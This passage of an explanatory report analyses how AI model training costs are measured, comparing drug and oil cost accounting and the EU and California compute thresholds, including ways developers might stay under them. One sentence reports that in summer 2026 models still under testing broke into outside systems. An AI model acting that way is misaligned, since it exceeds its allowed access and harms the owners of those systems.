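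None of these totals measures the cost of training. Anthropic has not yet received most of the computing, and it will use some of it to serve customers and some to develop models it hasn't designed yet. Some of the power and data centre contracts run for 20 years, much longer than the chip leases. But the commitments do show how little Anthropic can cut its costs in the short term. It typically books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that has to pay for its leased aircraft whether or not it fills the seats. If customers buy less than Anthropic expected, it could use the spare chips for research at almost no extra cost, though the accounts would still show the full price.

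### The case for more disclosure

Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, want the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to ask Anthropic to disclose more. Their first complaint is about Anthropic's dealings with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in it, sell it computing and offer its models to their own customers. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces, but Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each company or earns through each. It also has not filed its contracts to buy computing from them, although SEC rules require companies to disclose contracts on which they substantially depend.

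Strauss and O'Reilly's second complaint is that Anthropic does not report how many tokens its models process for customers, or its revenue and cost per token. It also does not report how much of its contracted capacity its suppliers have delivered or how much is in use. They point out that oil and gas producers already have to report how much they produce, their average prices and their average production costs, using common definitions. They think AI developers should do the same, with a common definition of a token.

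They are concerned with whether investors can judge the return on this capacity, but the figures would also help anyone studying training costs. Multiplying the number of tokens by the computing cost per token would give the cost of inference for customers. Subtracting that from the compute line would leave R&D compute, plus Anthropic's internal use of its models and any idle capacity. The figure on capacity in use would help to separate out the idle capacity.

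One objection to publishing the cost per token is that it would reveal commercially sensitive information. Forlini quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that its suppliers, who are also its competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. Publication would give every other rival the same insight. This objection is stronger for detailed contract terms than for company-wide averages, which oil producers publish even though they have competitors.

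A more serious difficulty is that tokens are less uniform than barrels of oil. Some tokenizers fit more text into each token than others, and a token from a large model takes much more computing than one from a small model. A common definition of a token could correct for the differences between tokenizers. Developers would have to report separate figures for each model or size class to account for the differences in computing, and they would probably resist that more strongly than reporting a single average.

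### What an audit can establish about one model

An auditor's opinion covers the accounts as a whole. It gives reasonable assurance that Anthropic's compute expense for 2025 was about $7.33 billion and belonged to that year. Anthropic may well keep internal records of what each model cost, but it doesn't have to publish them, and the opinion would not cover them. The SEC's review doesn't guarantee the figures either, and the prospectus cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

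The audited total shows that Anthropic can't have charged more than $7.33 billion of computing to any one model in 2025. For a model developed over two years, the limit is the sum of both years' totals. These limits rule out little besides very large claims. Even the $490 million that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4 is only 7% of Anthropic's compute expense for 2025.

Accounts would contain more information about individual models if developers capitalised them, because auditors would then have to check the amount recorded for each significant asset. But that amount would cover only spending from the day the company judged the model feasible, not earlier experiments. A regulator that wanted an audited figure for the full development cost would have to require a separate statement for each model and specify how the developer should divide the cost of shared research among its models.

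## Charging failures and shared research to one model

Drug companies test many compounds for every one they sell, and oil companies drill some dry wells. Economists and accountants in both industries have developed ways to charge the cost of failures to the successes, but they still disagree about which is right. Their methods are useful for AI models, although the comparison fails in several ways.

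### The cost of an approved drug

A drug candidate goes through laboratory and animal tests and then three phases of human trials before a regulator decides whether to approve it. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimated the cost of an approval from a confidential survey of ten companies, which covered 106 candidates that entered human trials between 1995 and 2007.

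On average, companies spent $25.3 million on a candidate in phase 1, $58.6 million in phase 2 and $255.4 million in phase 3. A candidate that completed all three would therefore cost about $339 million. But only 59.5% of candidates reached phase 2 and 21.1% reached phase 3, so the average candidate entering human trials cost

25.3 + 0.595 × 58.6 + 0.211 × 255.4 = $114 million.

DiMasi and colleagues estimated that 11.83% of these candidates would win approval. The cost of each approval therefore includes the cost of about 8.5 candidates, or $965 million.

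The next step adds the cost of research done before human trials. Companies can't link some of this work to a particular candidate, so the researchers used the companies' total budgets. They compared each year's early research spending with spending on trials five years later and concluded that early research made up 30.8% of the total. That adds $430 million and brings the cash cost to $1,395 million.

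The last step adds the cost of capital, which is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. (Drug researchers call this "capitalising", but they don't mean recording a cost as an asset.) At 10.5% a year above inflation, this raises the total to $2,558 million. The increase is the same as if the companies had tied up every dollar for about six years.

The physician Marcia Angell rejects this step, arguing that drug companies have to do research to stay in business and so have no alternative investment to give up. DiMasi and colleagues reply that the money is at risk like any other investment, and that anyone who disagrees can use the cash figure. With this step included, the total depends heavily on the rate. It is $1,653 million at 3%, a common rate for public spending, and $3,344 million at 15%.

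### Why another study got a much lower figure

*Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) used public company filings instead of a confidential survey. It found usable data for 63 of the 355 drugs that US regulators approved from 2009 to 2018. The companies had spent an average of $374 million on each successful drug. Including failures raised this to $1,032 million, and adding a 10.5% cost of capital raised it to $1,559 million. In the same 2018 prices, DiMasi and colleagues' estimate is about $2,800 million.

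Part of the difference comes from the companies in each sample. Large drug companies often don't report spending on individual drugs, so the filings mostly cover smaller companies, which may run cheaper trials. Wouters and colleagues also used a higher success rate, 13.8% for drugs entering human trials.

How a study counts early research matters more. Many companies start reporting a drug's costs only when it is well into development. Among the 19 drugs for which Wouters and colleagues had direct figures, early research typically made up about 10% of the full cost, compared with 43% in the older study. When they applied the 43% share to all 63 drugs, their average rose to $2,601 million, which closes more than four-fifths of the gap. This probably overcorrects, because a company that buys a drug partway through development has already paid for the early research in the purchase price. Leaving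 purchased drugs out of the adjustment gives $2,123 million, which closes a little under half of the gap. Much of the gap of over a billion dollars therefore comes from how the studies charge research that doesn't clearly belong to any one drug.

Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, criticises DiMasi and colleagues for adding the same percentage for early research to every drug, even if a government paid for the work. The percentage comes from company budgets, so Love goes too far in calling it just an assumption. But a ratio of company totals can't show what early research on a particular drug cost.

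Errors in success rates can also distort cost estimates. The original version of Wouters and colleagues' paper used 35.1% instead of 21.0% as the chance of approval for drugs entering phase 2. Correcting that number in 2022 raised the estimated average cost from $1,336 million to $1,559 million.

Statistical intervals don't capture these choices. When DiMasi and colleagues varied their inputs to allow for sampling error, all 1,000 simulations gave a cost between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion. Wouters and colleagues estimated an average below that range.

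*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) took a third approach and built up the cost from trial contracts. The table compares the three studies. DiMasi and colleagues' figures are in 2013 dollars, and the others are in 2018 dollars.

| Study | One successful drug | With failures | With failures and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
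| DiMasi and colleagues | $339 million (trials only) | $1,395 million | $2,558 million |
| Wouters and colleagues | $374 million | $1,032 million | $1,559 million |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | $173 million | $516 million | $879 million |

In each study, the figure that includes the most costs is between four and eight times the one that includes the fewest. Including failures can also change which products look expensive. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a successful cancer drug costs $85 million, about half the average for all drugs. Adding failures and the cost of capital raises the estimate to $1,209 million, well above the corresponding average, because only 4.1% of cancer candidates succeed.

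The average also overstates what a typical new drug costs, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) puts the average at $1.31 billion and the median, which is closer to the typical cost, at $708 million. The average is still the right figure for planning an industry's total spending.

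### Dry wells

Oil companies can choose between two ways of accounting for failed exploration. Under successful-efforts accounting, a company capitalises only the spending that led directly to productive wells, and it expenses the cost of dry wells. Under full-cost accounting, it capitalises everything it spends on finding and developing oil across a large area, then expenses the total gradually as it produces the oil.

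Suppose a company drills five wells for $10 million each and only one finds oil. Under successful efforts accounting, it records an asset of $10 million and an immediate expense of $40 million. Under full cost accounting, it records an asset of $50 million. Both methods eventually charge the whole $50 million, but at different times. If the oil turns out to be worth only $35 million, the full-cost company has to write off $15 million.

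According to AccountingTools' *Full cost method definition*, the argument for full cost accounting is that a company can't find oil without drilling some dry wells, so their cost is part of the cost of the productive one. Supporters of successful efforts accounting argue that a dry well has no future value, so its cost doesn't belong on the balance sheet.

US regulators tried and failed to settle on one method. The SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards* describes how the Financial Accounting Standards Board chose successful efforts in December 1977. Small producers protested that this would make their profits lower and more volatile, and so make it harder to raise money. In August 1978 the SEC overruled the board, and companies can still use either method. RBN Energy notes that producers drilling similar wells in the same areas can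 report markedly different results depending on the method they use.

AI developers don't have the same choice, since US rules generally require them to expense research and development. But an analyst can apply both methods to the invented ledger. Under successful efforts, the model would cost $228 million, which covers its final run and synthetic data, and the failed run and the experiments would count as losses. Under full cost, it would cost $614 million, which covers all the R&D compute.

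### Dividing a joint cost

The oil methods determine whether failures count, but a developer with two successful models also has to divide the cost of shared work between them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency, had a similar problem in the 1930s with dams that provided flood control, navigation and electricity. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Cost Allocation Problem* (Driessen, 1988) distinguishes the direct costs, which the agency could trace to a particular purpose, from the remaining joint costs.

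In the ledger, the final run and the synthetic data (lines A and B) are direct costs of the model. Suppose that the failed run and the experiments (C and D), which cost $386 million, also helped the developer produce a smaller model with direct costs of $76 million. The two models' direct costs are in a ratio of 3:1. If the developer divides the joint cost in the same ratio, the large model costs

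$228 million + ¾ × $386 million = about $518 million

and the small one about $172 million. Wouters and colleagues used this rule for staff and overheads when a company reported only a single total for all its drugs.

Proportional division is simple, but it can give strange results. If the developer doubled its direct spending on the small model to $152 million, the large model's share of the joint cost would fall from 75% to 60% and its total cost would fall to $460 million, even though nothing about the large model had changed.

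Economists use two tests to rule out unreasonable allocations. No product should be charged more than it would have cost to develop alone, or less than the extra spending it caused. Suppose the large model, developed alone, would have needed all $386 million of the shared work, and the small one only $120 million. The small model should then cost between $76 million and $196 million, and the large one between $494 million and $614 million. The 3:1 division passes both tests. An equal division fails because it would make the small model cost $269 million.

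*Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) compares proportional division with more sophisticated methods, including the Shapley value from game theory. To calculate the Shapley value, the developer imagines adding the models one at a time, in every possible order, and charges each model the extra cost it causes, averaged over the orders. If the large model comes first, it is charged all $386 million of the joint cost and the small one nothing. If the small model comes first, it is charged $120 million and the large one the other $266 million. The average charge is $60 million for the small model and $326 million for the large one, which brings the large model's total to $554 million.

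The Shapley value avoids the strange result above, because the large model's share no longer depends on how much the developer spends on the small model's final run. But the developer has to estimate how much research each model would have needed alone, and it has no records of that because it never developed either one alone.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The allocation rule matters even more for AI models than for drugs, because AI developers share more of their research between products. Most drug spending goes on trials of a particular compound. DiMasi and colleagues estimate that early research accounts for 31% of the cash cost of an approved drug, and companies can trace some of that research to particular compounds. In the ledger, experiments alone account for 55% of R&D compute spending, and an experiment on learning rates or data filtering could improve every model the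 developer trains for years.

Failed training runs are also harder to count than failed drugs. DiMasi and colleagues could estimate a success rate because they had a database of 1,442 drug candidates, and because a regulator either approves a drug or doesn't. No comparable public list of abandoned training runs exists. If half of a developer's full-size runs failed a third of the way through, there would be one failed run for each successful one, and the drug method would add the failed run's $48 million to the final run's $144 million. But a developer may make only a few full-size runs a year, too few to give a reliable failure rate.

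It also isn't always clear what counts as a failure. A developer can restart a run from a saved copy of the weights, release a disappointing model under a more modest name, or keep it private and use it to generate training data. A drug that fails its final trial can sometimes be used for something else, but the company can't usually use it to make the next drug.

A developer can learn from a run it throws away. After restarting SmolLM3, for example, Hugging Face could avoid the problem that caused the restart in later models. This is a good reason to spread the cost of a failed run over several models. Dry wells also provide information, but mostly about the rock nearby. However, lessons from AI training can become outdated quickly, and a developer can't know in advance how many models will benefit from them, so any period for spreading the cost is a guess.

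The hardest difference to deal with is that developers use some models to train others. Suppose the ledger's developer uses its $614 million model to train three smaller ones by distillation, each with a final run costing $10 million. The developer has spent $644 million in total. If an analyst adds the original model's full cost to each smaller model, the four models appear to cost about $2.5 billion. Charging the original model's cost only once avoids the double counting but makes it look as if anyone could produce each smaller model for $10 million.

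Two models can each contribute to the other's training. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, then used R1's outputs in V3's post-training. If an analyst included each model's full cost in the other's, the calculation would be circular. The analyst can avoid this by costing the stages separately, counting V3's pretraining toward R1 and R1's training toward the finished V3.

When the parent model belongs to another company, how much of its cost to count depends on whose costs are being estimated. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. An estimate of Cursor's costs should count the base model only at the price Cursor paid, if any. An estimate of all the resources behind Composer 2.5 should include at least part of what Moonshot AI spent on Kimi K2.5.

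### Four rules applied to the ledger

The table applies four allocation rules to the ledger's large model, with all computing priced at $2 a chip-hour. It leaves out staff costs, which would add up to $300 million. The fourth column adds a year's cost of capital at 10.5%, the rate used in the drug studies.

| Rule | Lines charged to the model | Cost | With a year's cost of capital | Question it answers |
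|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | A | $144 million | $159 million | What would it cost to repeat the run, with the data and methods already in hand? |
| Avoidable costs | A and B | $228 million | $252 million | What does one more model cost? |
| Shared work divided 3:1 | A, B and three-quarters of C and D | $518 million | $572 million | What did this model cost? |
| Everything to one model | A to D | $614 million | $678 million | What does it take to be able to make one? |

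Avoidable costs are those the developer would have saved by not making the model. They are the right measure for a developer deciding whether to train one more model using methods it has already worked out. DiMasi and colleagues doubt that the cost of one more drug has a clear meaning, because fixed costs are high and development varies so much from drug to drug. The idea is clearer for AI, since a developer with a working method can book the chips and do another run.

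The answer still depends on when the developer decides. The $228 million assumes that the failed run happened before the developer committed to this model. If the failed run was instead a first attempt at the same model, the developer could have avoided that cost too, and the total would be $276 million. Halfway through the final run, the developer could save only the unspent half of the $144 million.

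A developer that earned just $228 million from each model would never recover the $386 million of shared work. To judge whether a model was profitable, the developer has to include a share of that work in the model's cost. One way is to divide the shared work 3:1, and the two models' costs then add up to the $690 million the developer spent. No rule can make the division exact, though. With the stand-alone costs assumed earlier, any cost from $494 million to $614 million would be defensible for the large model.

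Charging everything to one model is appropriate for a newcomer that has no earlier research and wants to produce a single model. It is the wrong rule for adding up the costs of several models from one developer, because it counts the shared work each time. Even for a newcomer, it gives only a rough estimate. The newcomer could save money by copying published methods, but it might also need to repeat research that the ledger omits because the ledger's developer did it for earlier models.

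The cost of capital makes little difference to any of these figures. A full year's capital cost adds between $15 million and $64 million, depending on the rule, or about half as much if the developer spread its spending evenly over the year before release. In DiMasi and colleagues' study, the cost of capital added 83%, because a drug takes more than ten years to get from the laboratory to approval. Even at 25% a year, a rate that investors in a risky AI company might expect, the widest figure would rise only from $614 million to $768 million. Because the $2 rent already includes the chip owner's profit, the charge covers only the developer's wait between paying the rent and releasing the model.

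## Laws that count operations

The same model can fall above or below a legal threshold depending on which operations the law counts. The European Union and California both set thresholds in operations, but one threshold is ten times the other, and the laws count different operations.

### Why regulators chose training compute

Developers can work out from their plans how much compute a model will take, long before they have a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission, adds that outsiders can check the figure and that large amounts of compute are expensive, so the law applies to the developers with the most money.

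Scaling laws describe how models get steadily better at predicting the next token as developers use more compute in pretraining. Compute is less closely linked to what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2×10^22 operations. Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts average scores across many tests reasonably well but is unreliable for any single task. In one study they cite, researchers raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68% using about 2% of its original training compute.

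A given number of operations also yields more capability each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites an estimate that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

Some critics object to compute thresholds altogether. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper by the AI developer Cohere, argues against equating compute with capability, or capability with risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar concern in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier state bill with a compute threshold. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, complains that single-number thresholds depart from the technology-neutral approach in the rest of the EU's AI Act.

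These are good reasons not to judge a model by its operation count alone. They are weaker objections to using the count to choose which models to examine more closely, because the evidence critics prefer, such as test results, mostly becomes available after training.

### The EU's line

Under the AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act calls it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its provider, usually the developer that puts it on the EU market, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

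Providers can contest the presumption, but they have to supply the evidence, and their duties continue while the European Commission decides. They can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that safety measures have removed the risk. The Commission accepts that the standard for "most advanced" moves as capabilities improve, so a provider whose model only just passes 10^25 operations today could have a strong case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

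Because developers book compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they must keep monitoring the total, including after release.

The Act refers to "cumulative" compute, which an explanatory recital describes as covering activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines turn this into a general rule to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and give examples of what to include and exclude.

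| Activity | Does the developer have to count it? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
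| Exploratory research that helps only through lessons learnt by humans | No |
| Experiments in generating data that fail and whose results the developer discards | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and other auxiliary models | No |
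| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

A developer has to count the compute spent on discarded samples if it trains on others from the same batch. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. If it rejects the whole batch as a failed experiment, it doesn't have to count any. Keeping a single sample could therefore add a large amount of compute to the total, and the guidelines do not define how big a batch is.

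AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind built in 2017, shows why a count of training compute has to include generating the training data. The program learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4×10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

Erben and colleagues would count synthetic data that a developer makes for one particular model and that depends on that model's current state, such as AlphaGo Zero's games, but not a dataset that other models could use equally well. The Commission instead asks whether the data is public. That is easier to check, but a private dataset used for five models then counts in full towards each of them.

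The Commission uses a narrower count for its lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose", and includes only compute that directly updates the weights. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If Cursor did 85% of Composer 2.5's training, it used more than five times the base model's training compute and would be well over that limit.

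The estimate has to be accurate within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A developer that reports 8×10^24 operations could therefore have used up to 1.04×10^25 and still be within that margin. Even 30% may be hard to achieve. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, each with one based on the hardware and one based on the architecture, and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, whereas the Commission lets developers choose either method.

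### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, the Commission body responsible for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) says that more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received requests, and that the Commission has not published the full list.

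The counting rules do not seem to have changed. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes changes that mainly concern other parts of the law, such as later deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The July 2025 guidelines also appear to be current. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a developer could still challenge what the Commission includes in the count.

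Outsiders can't easily check how the rule works in practice. *Article 52*, as reproduced on the European Commission's page, requires an up-to-date public list of systemic-risk models, but none seems to have been published yet. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that developers have partly set for themselves. That criticism also applies to the compute count, since the developer chooses the method, makes the assumptions and decides which experiments failed.

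### The American definitions

The first compute threshold in force was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, wrote that the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% at roughly that point.

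California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, but it specifies that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company that builds on another developer's model therefore starts from that model's total. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues.

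SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. It specifies what the total must include but has no exclusions, so a regulator could argue that generating data is part of training. But a developer reading the text naturally would probably count only the final run.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, also published a method in 2024. It is narrower than the EU's and concentrates on training the final model. Many published estimates are narrower still. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* says that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. Checking a model against the EU's threshold with such an estimate leaves out some of the compute that the threshold is meant to cover.

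### The ledger under each count

The invented ledger has a final run of 9×10^25 operations (line A), private synthetic data (B), a failed full-size run (C) and experiments (D).

| What counts | Lines | Operations | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final run, as in the natural reading of SB 53 | A | 9×10^25 | Over | Under |
| The Commission's guidelines | A and B | 1.05×10^26 | Over | Over |
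| The guidelines plus the failed run | A to C | 1.35×10^26 | Over | Over |
| All R&D compute | A to D | 2.55×10^26 | Over | Over |

The boundary makes no difference to this developer in the EU, because the final run alone is nine times the threshold. In California, it determines whether the law applies to the model. For a developer a tenth of the size, the boundary would matter in the EU instead. The final run would take 9×10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, and synthetic data would bring the total to 1.05×10^25, above it.

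Under the guidelines, the failed run probably doesn't count, because it contributed nothing to the final weights. If the developer had resumed training from weights saved partway through that run, the operations up to that point would count.

Small exemptions can matter near a threshold. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out activities that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. The synthetic data accounts for 14% of lines A and B, so under that rule the developer could leave it out of the count and stay below 10^26.

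### How developers could stay under a threshold

**Distillation** is probably the largest gap in the EU's count. Suppose the ledger's developer keeps its large model private and uses it as a teacher. The teacher, with 400 billion active parameters, generates 2 trillion tokens of training data, which takes about 1.6×10^24 operations. The developer then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, which takes another 3.6×10^24. The student's official total is 5.2×10^24, about half the EU threshold, and excludes the 1.05×10^26 operations that went into making the teacher.

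Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in this way can cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by up to a factor of ten. At a factor of ten, the student would perform like a model trained from scratch with 3.6×10^25 operations.

The teacher model might also fall outside the EU's rules. An article in Huxiu points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The article describes this as a serious flaw after the incidents of summer 2026, in which models that companies were still testing broke into outside systems. The gap is narrower in California, where a company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer even if it never releases the model.

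If the law counted the teacher's training compute in full, every small model distilled from a frontier system would inherit that system's total, and the law would treat a model that runs on a phone as one of the most advanced in the world. A developer that distilled from a competitor's model might not know the total. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adjusting the student's total for the compute that distillation saved. This fits the law's purpose better, but the saving varies from case to case, and a regulator would have to estimate it.

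**Data generation** offers another way to stay under a threshold if the law doesn't count it. A developer planning a final run of 1.05×10^26 operations could instead use 1.5×10^25 of them to make better data and shorten the run to 9×10^25, which gives lines A and B of the ledger. The model might be just as good, but under the natural reading of SB 53 it would no longer be a frontier model. The Commission's total would stay the same unless the developer published the data. Publication would let everyone else use the data, including competitors, which may be enough to deter most developers.

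**Splitting a run** into stages no longer works well as a way to stay under a threshold. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the large pretraining run as development of the same model, so releasing a new version does not reset the count. SB 53 also counts the compute used for later modifications. Splitting the work between companies could still work in the EU. If one company trained a model with 9×10^24 operations and an unconnected company added 2.5×10^24, the total would be 1.15×10^25, which is over the EU threshold. But the second company's share would be only 28% of the original, too little to make it a provider under the one-third test. The Commission could designate the model, but only if it found out about it. A developer could also build a product from several separate models, each below the threshold, since the EU counts the compute of other models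 only if the developer combines their weights.

Neither count includes **inference**. A developer can train a smaller model and let it work for longer on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can make up for training with about 100 times less compute. That is expensive for a product with millions of users, but less so for someone who needs only a few very good answers, perhaps to plan a cyberattack.

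No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has used any of these methods to avoid a threshold. Most have ordinary commercial uses, which makes it hard for a regulator to tell avoidance from good engineering. Companies distil models, for example, mainly because small ones are cheaper to run.

### Whether research should count

In the ledger, experiments use more operations than the final run, and the EU's rule leaves them all out. The practical argument for excluding them is that experiments often serve several models, so a regulator that counted them would need a rule for dividing them among models. Depending on that rule, the total for the ledger's model could be anywhere from 1.05×10^26 to 2.55×10^26 operations, and the developer would have an incentive to assign its experiments to a model that was already over the threshold. Developers also have to estimate the total before pretraining,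 when they know roughly how long the run will be but not how much research they will do afterwards.

Counting the operations used in research would also give a developer near the threshold a reason to skip experiments, including tests of safer training methods. Failed experiments add operations without making the model more capable, so including them would make the total a worse guide to the capability the law is meant to detect.

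The case against excluding experiments is that successful ones let a developer get more from each operation in the final run. If two developers do final runs of the same size, the one that did ten times as much research will probably have the better model, but the law treats them alike. By the rough conversion used for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs account for only 16% to 34% of the operations in R&D compute, so the regulator does not see most of the effort.

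The exclusion also makes the count harder to verify. A regulator could check a total for all R&D compute against a cloud company's records, but it has to rely on the developer's labels for the narrower total.

For a threshold that applies to individual models, the arguments for leaving out research compute seem stronger, because including it would require dividing it arbitrarily among models. Asking companies to report their total R&D compute separately is a better way to address the objections to leaving it out.

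That judgement assumes that people do the research. The Commission exempts compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". If an AI system runs experiments, interprets the results and rewrites the training code, a human may not have learnt anything. The general rule, which covers all compute that contributes to capabilities, might then apply. That would add the 1.2×10^26 operations in line D of the ledger and raise the official total from 1.05×10^26 to 2.25×10^26. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the Commission may have to settle this question soon. It has said that its list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

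### How many models are over each line

Public counts of models by training compute come mostly from Epoch AI's database and are out of date. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that may have passed that level. Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of December 2024, and no known models above 10^26.

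At least two models have probably passed 10^26 operations since then. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, which implies about 3×10^26 operations at 35% utilisation. The total would be under 10^26 only if utilisation were below about 11%. GPT-4.5, at about 185 million chip-hours, would have passed 10^26 at any utilisation above 15%. Both calculations assume 16-bit arithmetic. The number of models above either threshold is certainly higher now, but the largest developers publish too little for outsiders to count them reliably.

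The number of models above the threshold matters because regulators have limited staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people, which is fewer than two per model even for the 20 models of late 2024. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

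Whether to raise the threshold depends on its purpose. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, when training compute for notable models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, a threshold that kept its position relative to the frontier would have risen to between 6×10^26 and 1.3×10^27 operations by December 2026. To keep covering models of the same capability, the threshold would instead have had to fall as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every nine months, the threshold would now be about 6×10^23 operations and would cover far more models than 36 people could examine.

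An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have kept the level of capability fixed without repeated amendments. But it would also have required developers to predict a model's performance before training it, and regulators had turned to counting operations because such predictions are difficult. The legislature dropped the idea from the final bill.

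## Laws that count dollars

The final version of SB 1047 covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. After the bill was vetoed, New York's legislature used the same two tests in its own 2025 bill, then replaced them in 2026 with a test of the developer's revenue.

### Operations and dollars together

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation, required the developer to value the computing at average cloud prices at the start of training, using its own reasonable assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that the cost test was a response to critics who expected cheaper computing to push many non-frontier models past 10^26 operations.

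The word "and" mattered a great deal, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, because a model had to meet the cost test as well as the operation count. Adding the cost test could therefore only reduce the number of models the law covered. The performance test in the early draft was an alternative to the operation count, so it could only increase that number.

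In 2024, the bill's $100 million threshold excluded no models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because that much computation cost more than $100 million. On the ledger's assumptions, 10^26 operations take 80 million chip-hours, which cost $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has recently improved by 49% a year. If rental prices per operation fell at that pace, the same run would cost $108 million after one year and $72 million after two, when the bill would no longer cover it. After five years, a developer could use about 4.6×10^26 operations before spending $100 million. The bill also raised the threshold each year for inflation, which would have excluded still more models.

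From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar threshold. Once models were excluded because they cost too little, the agency could not have brought them back by lowering the operations threshold.

SB 1047 was about specific harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and a model that can help cause them doesn't become safer when more people can afford to train it. Supporters of the cost test could reply that a model anyone can train for $20 million is no longer at the frontier, and that small companies shouldn't have to meet requirements meant for very large ones. That is reasonable if a law is about the newest models rather than specific harms.

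### Whose price

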